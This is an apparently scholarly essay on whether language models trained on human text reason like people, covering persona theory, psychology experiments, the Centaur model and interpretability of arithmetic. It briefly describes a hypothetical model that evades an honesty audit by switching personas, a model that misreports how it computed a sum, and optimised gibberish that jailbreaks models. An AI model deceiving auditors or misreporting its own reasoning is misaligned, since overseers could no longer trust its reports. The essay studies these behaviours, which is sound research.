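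Some mistakes fit the theory less well. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Optimised strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a network simulating the Assistant badly, as an author might give a character a wrong fact by accident. This is reasonable case by case, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if every inhuman mistake counts as bad simulation, mistakes can't show that the model has stopped simulating a person.

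### What might lie behind the persona

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the psychology of the Assistant character explains an AI assistant's behaviour. They describe two opposite pictures. In one, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals and could in principle drop the mask. In the other, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. It has no goals, and any goals in its outputs belong to the simulated characters.

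They don't think current evidence is enough to choose between these views. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. They count this as evidence against the more extreme shoggoth views, because a network with strong goals of its own might be expected to show them outside dialogues too.

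The result of another test fits less well. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will ask for help with a harmless dice problem if a coin lands heads, and for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the pre-trained model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Sonnet 4.5 therefore favoured the result that the Assistant would prefer, even though it was completing the user's words. On the shoggoth picture, this is because the network itself has acquired the preference, while on the operating-system picture it is because the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters.

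Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might choose which persona to use. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The denials could be identical. But if the model switches to Bob, no character is lying, so an auditor who examined only the personas' honesty would miss the deception.

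How far personas explain behaviour may also change as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas because they already provide a flexible way to pursue goals. But networks have learned superhuman chess and Go from random weights, without any human games, so training can also produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. Evidence on whether post-training teaches language models new abilities is mixed. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes in one study, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded a lot, but they think it could become less useful in future.

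### Predicting a writer and being one

Predicting what a writer will write is a different task from being that writer, and often a harder one. A pupil who gets 3,470 for 347 × 28 has made a slip. To predict the pupil's answer well, a model has to account for the right answer, the slips pupils tend to make and how common each one is. It also has to estimate from the rest of the page how careful this pupil is.

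Predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a page gives the number 8,633, followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer could have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. If the primes have several hundred digits, the writer's computer can still multiply them almost instantly, while the model has to solve the problem that makes RSA encryption hard to break. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore need abilities that no writer has. Real models predict imperfectly, but the training objective doesn't limit them to human ability or require them to use human methods.

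The internal states of a predictor and a writer differ as well. The hidden process in Shai and colleagues' Mess3 experiment is always in exactly one state, whereas the transformer represents a probability for each state. Similarly, a model predicting the text of an angry letter needs a state that represents the writer as probably angry. The angry words cause this state in the model, whereas in the writer an insult caused the anger, which then caused the words.

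This difference narrows when a model writes, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input. If an insult in a dialogue leads the model to predict anger from the Assistant, and this prediction makes angry words more likely, then the prediction has some of the causes and effects of anger. The functional version of the claim is therefore more plausible for a persona that a model is writing than for a person whose text it is only reading.

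### A theorem against learning human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that even the behavioural version is infeasible. It presents a proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast with the complexity of the situations for any method to be practical. If the proof applied to human text, it would also rule out the two stronger versions, since both imply human-like behaviour.

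They imagine an engineer who can collect error-free examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the chance that a random guess succeeds. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it is at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. If random guessing succeeds half the time, then with n = 100 and d = 2 the program has to be right only 50.01% of the time. The engineer's method can also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

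The proof relies on a problem that Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input consists of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to determine which is true.

Suppose a fast method for learning human behaviour exists. We run it several times on the labelled strings and test each resulting program on new ones. If a perfect short program exists, the method should find one that beats guessing, and if no short program can beat guessing, every program it finds will fail the test. The test would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. Their conclusion, like most results of this type, depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions related to P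 ≠ NP.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to running the method on the labelled strings. A method meant to learn human behaviour might do that well but fail on arbitrary strings. It then wouldn't solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works if the method has to succeed on every distribution of examples that a fast process could generate, but then it shows only that some of those distributions can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

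Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do so years ago. It would also apply to the trivial task of deciding whether an image is brighter than average grey. A problem that is hard in general can be easy in the cases that matter, and human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

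According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a fast process can generate, a condition that human behaviour presumably meets. This doesn't answer the objection, because a process can be fast and still be hard to learn. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, is one example, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn. People can compute a hash with pen and paper, but the learning problem may become much easier if the training data include their working, and removing the working makes the problem artificial. *Modern Alchemy*, a later paper by Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, still cites the theorem as showing that nobody can make a mind in practice.

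Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that a physical process has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, their existence would be an extraordinarily unlikely accident. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that making such a being is intractable by any means. It is less relevant to the human-data claim, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned.

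The theorem concerns human-likeness, so the high competence of current AI systems doesn't refute it. A brilliant proof that no person would have written is outside Bₛ and so counts as a failure. The more relevant evidence is that language models usually answer ordinary questions with sentences a person might write. A random string of a hundred characters is almost never a sentence, so these models beat chance by a huge margin. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless hold that existing systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard, and that however much AI improves, it "will be off by light-years". Success at ordinary lengths can't contradict a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit. But it does suggest that human text is not one of the unlearnable distributions, at least at the lengths people deal with.

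Without the theorem, the behavioural version remains possible, but the stronger versions gain no support.

### Copying porcelain and copying computers

Supporters of the human-data claim might respond by collecting more similarities between models and people. Guest and colleagues argue that this is a good way to identify a substance but a bad way to identify a computation. They illustrate the difference with two historical cases of copying.

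Chinese porcelain reached Europe centuries before the alchemist Johann Böttger produced true porcelain in Saxony in 1708. A potter could compare each new attempt with a Chinese bowl for whiteness, hardness and translucency. The more properties matched, the more confident the potter could be that the material was the same, and very few recipes produce it.

In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies set out to clone IBM's System/360 computers. The clones, which first appeared in 1971, had to run IBM's programs and give the same outputs, but their internal designs could differ greatly from the originals. One model, the ES-1040, handled instructions in a way that did not seem to come from any Western machine. Nobody could have learned this from a list of matching outputs, because an unlimited number of designs can run the same programs.

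Guest and colleagues direct this argument at neuroscientists who regard the brain as a computer but judge neural networks by how well they correlate with brain recordings and behaviour. The argument also applies to language models. If the mind is a kind of computation, a model's agreement with people on a hundred tasks supports the claim that it behaves as they do, but doesn't establish that it uses the same algorithms.

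Guest and colleagues go further and call correlations "utterly misleading" for anyone who regards the mind as a computer. One of their examples is a pair of identical laptops whose screens are uncorrelated because one user is watching a video and the other is programming. But the screens would match if the laptops had the same inputs and starting state, so the example shows only that a comparison has to control the inputs. Their stronger example is that a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a computer on a single circuit board, can play the same video on very different hardware.

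Correlations can also involve evidence other than final answers, such as Sternberg's response times, which can make one algorithm more likely than another without ruling out all the others. The engineers who cloned the IBM machines had the further advantage of access to IBM's documents. If they knew every instruction and what it did, they didn't have to infer this from a library of programs. Nobody has a comparable specification of the mind, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same outputs.

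### Signs that training selects

Behaviour that is good evidence of an inner state in a person may be poor evidence of it in a language model. Suppose frustrated people complain 50% of the time and other people 1% of the time. A complaint then multiplies the odds of frustration by 50. But a model trained to continue human text will produce a complaint wherever people usually complain, and it may do so whether or not any of its states plays the role of frustration. If the complaint is about equally likely either way, it barely changes the odds. Philosophers call this the gaming problem. Training on human writing is enough to produce the signs of an inner state, without any intention to deceive.

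The related mimicry argument compares signs of feeling in a model's words with mimicry in nature. A wasp's stripes warn birds that it can sting. Hoverflies have similar stripes because birds avoid insects that look like wasps. The stripes are no evidence that a hoverfly can sting, since their resemblance to a wasp's is enough to explain them. Similarly, if a model's words exist because they resemble what a feeling person would write, we don't need a feeling to explain them.

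One reply is that the best way to mimic a feature may be to have it. Biologists long considered the viceroy butterfly a harmless mimic of the foul-tasting monarch, until experiments with birds showed that viceroys taste bad too. So mimicry doesn't show that the imitated feature is missing. But biologists needed those experiments because they couldn't tell from the viceroy's wings whether it tasted bad. Similarly, someone who argues that a model must have human-like feelings to write about them so well is relying on premise 2 again, and has to support it with evidence other than the writing.

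The problem is less serious for abilities defined by getting correct results. A system that imitates someone good at multiplication by giving correct answers to new problems is multiplying, whatever method it uses. But a system can produce the signs of frustration or panic without the state that causes them in people.

Marks and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded this, because it made the model play worse. But human writing describes many people who panic and then make bad decisions, so pre-training could have taught the model to imitate both the words and the mistakes. An intervention could test whether a single internal state causes both, as panic does in people, or whether each has a separate cause.

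## Whether language models match people in psychological experiments

Psychologists learn how people reason partly from the mistakes people make in experiments, and researchers have now given many of those experiments to language models. The results are most relevant to the behavioural version of the human-data claim, which holds only if models share people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

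### Arguments with believable conclusions

Consider these two arguments:

All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.

All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, because the readers who write essays or work as professors might not include any students. People often accept the first but are much less likely to accept the second. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter changes people's judgment while the logic stays the same.

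In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave newly written problems of this kind to people and to five language models. Both groups judged the arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. On easier problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, neither group showed a reliable effect of believability on accuracy.

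They also used the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and have to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They need to turn over the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3. Many more get it right if the cards stand for customers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The correct choices are then the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Three of the models also did significantly better with realistic rules, and the other two did better, but not significantly.

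The models resembled people in more than accuracy, since they were less confident about the comparisons and two-premise arguments that took people longer. But they made different mistakes on the card task, where people tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. The models did this less often, and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as the F. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people and models may arrive at their choices differently, though the models' errors also varied with the scoring method.

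### Content effects in newer models

These models are old. *Rationality Check!* (2025) reports that two somewhat newer ones, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, beat people on several reasoning tasks but still had trouble with belief bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. The table shows the accuracy of six of these models and the gap in percentage points.

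| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

The content effect has almost disappeared in the best models tested. Poddar and colleagues point out that these models learned from human language but work more like formal logic engines than like people.

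The large gaps in the weaker models are harder to interpret because the test counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 problems on which logic and belief agree are invalid arguments, and 58 of the 78 on which they conflict are valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. Its general reluctance to accept arguments would produce a gap of about 43 points even if it ignored their content, so its measured gap of 46.9 points is little evidence of a human-like bias.

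Stronger models still show a content effect on the selection task. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on arbitrary rules about cards and on rules about obligations, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves." All nine did better on the obligations, as people do. But their accuracy can differ greatly from people's. For example, gpt-oss-120b solved every obligation problem and 70% of the arbitrary ones, while fewer than 10% of people usually solve the arbitrary version.

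Other biases look less human. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on six biases, using pairs of business decisions that differed only in an irrelevant detail. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, affected the models in the same direction as people. Describing a choice as a gain or a loss shifted the models' decisions in the opposite direction from people's. Three more biases also leaned in the opposite direction in all seven models, but each bias had only five test items, so this could be chance.

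Psychologists often attribute such biases to quick, intuitive judgments that slower thinking can correct. If a model's written reasoning worked like slow thinking, writing more of it should reduce the bias. Kraishan found no reliable reduction, but the test covered a limited range. GPT-5.1, for example, wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring on all five items, but five items were too few for statistical significance.

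In a much broader comparison, *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning and ran 50 models on them. The results were also mixed. On text experiments, the best model's average answers matched people's with an R² of 0.59, while two halves of the human participants matched each other with an R² of 0.93. Larger and newer models matched people better, but improvement was much slower than on mathematics or coding tests. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident, so superior ability can't explain all of the difference between models' and people's answers. Answers also varied much more between people than between repeated runs of the same model on the same question.

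### A model trained on ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's choices in experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and named the collection Psych-101. A typical entry describes two slot machines, B and C, and records which one the person chose each time and how many points they won.

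The team created Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, without scoring its predictions of the surrounding text. They used a version of LoRA, so they trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment. A model for a slot-machine experiment, for example, might estimate each machine's value from its past payouts and usually choose the better one. The table gives each model's average loss (−log p, lower is better) on the choices people made. Guessing at random between two options gives a loss of 0.69.

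| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave people's choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. It predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

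The other rows show how far this success extends. The new story replaced spaceships flying to planets with magic carpets, but the experiment otherwise worked the same way. The next test offered three options, while Psych-101 had experiments with two options or more than three, but none with three. Random guessing on this test would score 1.10, and the cognitive model did hardly better, so beating it meant little. Centaur's lead over Llama is more informative. The logic questions came from a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning.

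Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own in three experiments, giving it its own earlier choices as input. In a slot-machine task, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with people's 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In a second task, its runs showed the same mixture of learning strategies as the human participants. In the third, which used simple economic games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%, and people also predict other people better than the agent.

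The team then tested whether Centaur's internal activity predicted brain activity better than Llama's, using recordings from the language areas of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Training on choices improved the predictions very little. Across layers, Centaur's correlation was 0.007 higher (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant gain.

Psychologists disagreed about what Centaur had achieved. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who was not involved, called it "pretty impressive" in The New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. Several others doubted whether it mimics human cognitive processes, O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*.

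### Removing the instructions

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu raise the concern that Centaur predicts choices without using the description of the experiment. They removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further by changing the prompts for the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each turn. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J. In a third they deleted everything except the list of choices, which left no information about what the options were or what rewards they gave.

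Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four when it had only the list of choices. But it did significantly better on every task with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, though they accept that it is sensitive to context.

The instruction to choose option J is a weaker test than it seems, because Liu and Ding scored Centaur against the choices of people who had never received it. If someone in the record keeps choosing option I, they are evidently not following the instruction, so an accurate predictor should disregard it.

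The condition with only the choices is more revealing, because Centaur can use only patterns in their sequence, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. These patterns are real features of human behaviour, but a model can use them without representing the task. So predicting choices better than a cognitive model does doesn't show that Centaur is a better account of how people perform the task.

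Sequential patterns also make predicting a person easier than simulating one. Suppose someone finds that slot machine B pays more than C and settles on it, repeating their previous choice 90% of the time. A program that always gives the previous choice a probability of 0.9 will predict this person far better than guessing would, with an average loss of 0.33. But if the program plays by itself, it will switch from B to C as readily as from C to B, so in the long run it will choose each machine half the time, whatever they pay.

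This difference matters to researchers who want to try experiments on a model before recruiting people. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) evaluated Centaur as a synthetic participant of this kind, testing both its predictions and the behaviour it generates. They judged that it has not yet reached the standard of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

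### Human limits and human mechanisms

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues argue that Centaur lacks the most basic mechanistic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. For example, most people can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once. A transformer's attention can reach every digit in its input, so nothing in its design makes it fail on longer lists. Training on human data can teach it to imitate failures at the lengths in that data, but it would still lack the limit that causes them in people.

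Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any cognitive mechanism. They argue that a real theory of the mind has to exclude some behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, for example, but the method that produced Centaur could probably fit data in which they did. Centaur's poor predictions of an artificial agent show that the trained model has picked up human patterns, but they don't answer the objection that the same method could have learned inhuman ones just as well.

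Orr and colleagues also point out that people and Centaur did different experiments. In a go/no-go task, people watch a screen, press a button quickly for some signals and hold back for others. Centaur received a written account of the task. Nobody gave the written version to people, so a match between their responses and Centaur's doesn't show that they did the same thing.

Other models can reproduce some of Centaur's results. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) described one of the main experiments to language models that had no task-specific training. Some of them fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and models without such training also matched brain recordings closely. The researchers warn against explaining a model's human-like output by the mechanism that produces the same output in people, an error they call the ascription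 fallacy.

Binz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They present Centaur as a model that predicts behaviour, and describe turning it into a theory of cognition as the next step. They demonstrated one way to do this with data from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, had approved each one. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a hypothesis from the data, which was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

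This rule explained the choices better than the original study's theories, but worse than Centaur. The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these cases, people had picked a product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. The team then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

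Centaur's predictions showed the researchers which choices were predictable, and so what their theory had to explain. The resulting theory describes people's strategy in terms anyone can check, but it doesn't show that Centaur uses the same strategy.

### Why better predictors became worse models of readers

People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times give a more continuous measure of expectations than choices do. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability. This is a language model's loss on the word, in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If a language model's surprisal predicts how long people spend on each word, its predictions are probably similar to people's expectations.

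Until about 2022, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe how this trend then reversed. They plotted many models' accuracy at predicting words against how well the models' surprisals accounted for reading times. As accuracy increased, the fit to reading times first improved, then declined. The pattern was the same whether the reading times came from people pressing a key to reveal each word or from eye tracking.

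Oh and Linzen attribute the decline to models' superhuman memory, including what they remember from training. For example, a reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born might give "Tupelo" a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits of surprisal, after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has memorised the fact might give it a probability of 0.95, or 0.07 bits. If each bit slows a reader by 4 milliseconds (an invented figure), the reader slows down by 24 milliseconds but the model's surprisal predicts only 0.3, so a less knowledgeable model would predict the slowdown better.

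Training data can easily produce this difference. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also retain much more of their training text than people retain of what they read. Consistent with this, large models underestimate how long people spend reading proper names, and the error grows with model size. Training on some biology or physics text improves a model's predictions of how experts in those subjects read, but too much makes them worse.

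Models also retain the current text more accurately than people do. When a passage repeats, a model may give each repeated word a probability near one, which predicts a much larger speed-up than readers show. People reading "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" lose track of which animal did what, and surprisal doesn't predict how much they slow down at "ate". Weakening a model's access to earlier words usually makes its surprisals fit reading times better.

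Oh and Linzen propose building models with more human-like memory. Researchers could train them on about as much text as a person might encounter, edit out facts that most readers don't know, or make the model's memory of earlier words fade. They could also return to recurrent networks, which have to compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, or change the training objective to give some credit for other plausible cities when the right answer is "Tupelo". Most of the evidence so far comes from people reading ordinary text, so Oh and Linzen also want experiments that check whether each reader knows the relevant fact.

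Differences in memory may not fully explain why models don't match people. People often get stuck on "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, and surprisal greatly underestimates their difficulty. A model might have less difficulty because it can track several interpretations at once. But people may also have to go back and reinterpret the sentence, and next-word probabilities might not capture the time this takes, even in a model whose memory is as limited as a person's.

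The reversal counts against a simple version of the human-data claim, in which more human text and better prediction always make a model more human-like. Training rewards a model for predicting the word the writer used, not for matching what a reader expects. Beyond a certain point, a model that gets better at predicting the writer's word gets worse at matching the reader's expectations.

### Conditions that separate rival mechanisms

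A behavioural test reveals something about mechanism only if the rival mechanisms predict different results in it. A memory that loses digits and one that keeps them all will both repeat a list of four, so distinguishing them requires a longer list, such as one of forty digits.

A model can fit people's choices well on average but fail on the few that would distinguish its mechanism from another. Suppose an experiment has 1,000 choices, and two models differ on only 20 of them. The first gives every choice that people made a probability of 0.6. The second does the same for 980 choices but gives the other 20 a probability of only 0.2. The likelihood ratio for those 20 choices is 3²⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of the first model, but the models' average losses differ by only 0.022. The second model could match the first model's average by raising its probability for the other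 980 choices from 0.6 to 0.614, and it would still predict the 20 choices badly. Bowers and colleagues complain that nobody put Centaur through severe tests, and a good average over millions of choices can't replace those tests.

The selection task shows how to design a better test. When people wrongly choose the cards that the rule mentions, they may be looking for cases that confirm the rule, which is confirmation bias. Or they may simply be picking cards that match its words, which is matching bias. Take the cards 7, 8, b and B, and the rule that if the number is prime, the letter is lowercase. Both biases predict the same choice, but adding "not" to the rule separates them:

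| Rule | Correct | Confirmation bias | Matching bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If prime, then lowercase | 7 and B | 7 and b | 7 and b |
| If prime, then not lowercase | 7 and b | 7 and B | 7 and b |

People tend to keep choosing the matching cards, which counts against confirmation bias. Abe and colleagues ran this test on language models, using rules about obligations as well as arbitrary ones. On obligations without a "not", gpt-oss-20b chose the card that would confirm the second half of the rule in 45% of problems, but in only 5% when the second half contained a "not". Confirmation bias would make both figures high. A system that reasoned correctly half the time and matched words the other half would produce 50% and 0%, which is close to these results.

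This test separates two biases, but it doesn't establish that a model matches words for the same reason as people. Abe and colleagues note that transformers have long had trouble with negation. A model might make matching errors because it handles "not" badly everywhere, and testing it on negation in other tasks would help to check this. The method also depends on the model making mistakes. gpt-oss-120b made none on rules about obligations, so its answers there can't show which procedure it used. It did make some on arbitrary rules, but it chose the confirming card more often when the rule contained a "not", which is the opposite of what matching predicts.

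Famous test questions are especially uninformative, because a model may have read the answers. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that someone is more likely to have a certain job and belong to an activist group than to have the job at all. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev answered the original version of this problem, published in 1983, correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. Remembering the published answer would explain this, although the edit may also have pushed Jev towards the wrong answer. An investigator who used only the original problem would have concluded that Jev doesn't commit the fallacy.

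Lampinen and colleagues point out that even a content effect that appears on new problems has at least two possible explanations. Models may copy the bad arguments that people write, or they may learn from mostly true text that believable conclusions are usually correct, as people might learn from experience. In the second case, models would resemble people because both learned about the same world, rather than because models acquired the bias from human reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest testing this by changing the training data. For example, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without the bad arguments. The bias should shrink in the second model if models copy it from people, but remain if they learn it from mostly true text.

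## What has been found inside models trained on human text

Behavioural experiments can show whether a language model makes the same mistakes as people, but they give only indirect evidence of how it arrives at its answers. Researchers with internal access can trace a calculation through a model, or change one of its internal states and see what happens. They have done this for arithmetic, character traits, emotions and self-report, and others have compared models' activations with recordings of people's brains. The evidence for the human-data claim is much stronger for some of these functions than for others.

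### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. They then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, gets this answer without writing out any steps.

*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method that replaces part of a network with a more interpretable component trained to imitate it. The component is made of features that each usually respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers work backwards from the network's answer to find which features contributed to it, then alter some of those features to check whether the answer changes as expected.

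Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, where features that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

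This method does not need to carry a 1, because the rough estimate supplies the tens digit. If the model picks the nearest number with the right last digit, the estimate can be off by up to 4 without changing the answer. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95, because 85 is closer.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But it had used the same features as before to produce its answer in that conversation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. An investigator who trusted the explanation would have inferred the wrong algorithm.

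The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

These results count against the algorithmic version of the human-data claim, at least for sums that the model answers in one go. Like many people, though, the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. It also uses intermediate results as a person doing mental arithmetic would, which fits the functional version. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 would normally make the model answer 9, but here they also contribute to the multiplication that gives 27.

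### Adding by rotation

Other models appear to represent numbers geometrically. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each model represents a number a approximately as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each T, the cosine and sine give a position on a circle, which repeats every time a increases by T. Combining this circle with the straight line given by a makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

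To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Steps in a full turn | 36 | 59 | Total, after removing full turns | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

The circle with 100 steps would be enough to identify a number's last two digits if the model could read angles perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle with 10 steps they are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is much easier to read. The straight-line part distinguishes numbers such as 95 and 195, which have the same position on both circles.

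To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Inserting the full activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, while a polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore seems to contain most of the information that GPT-J uses for addition.

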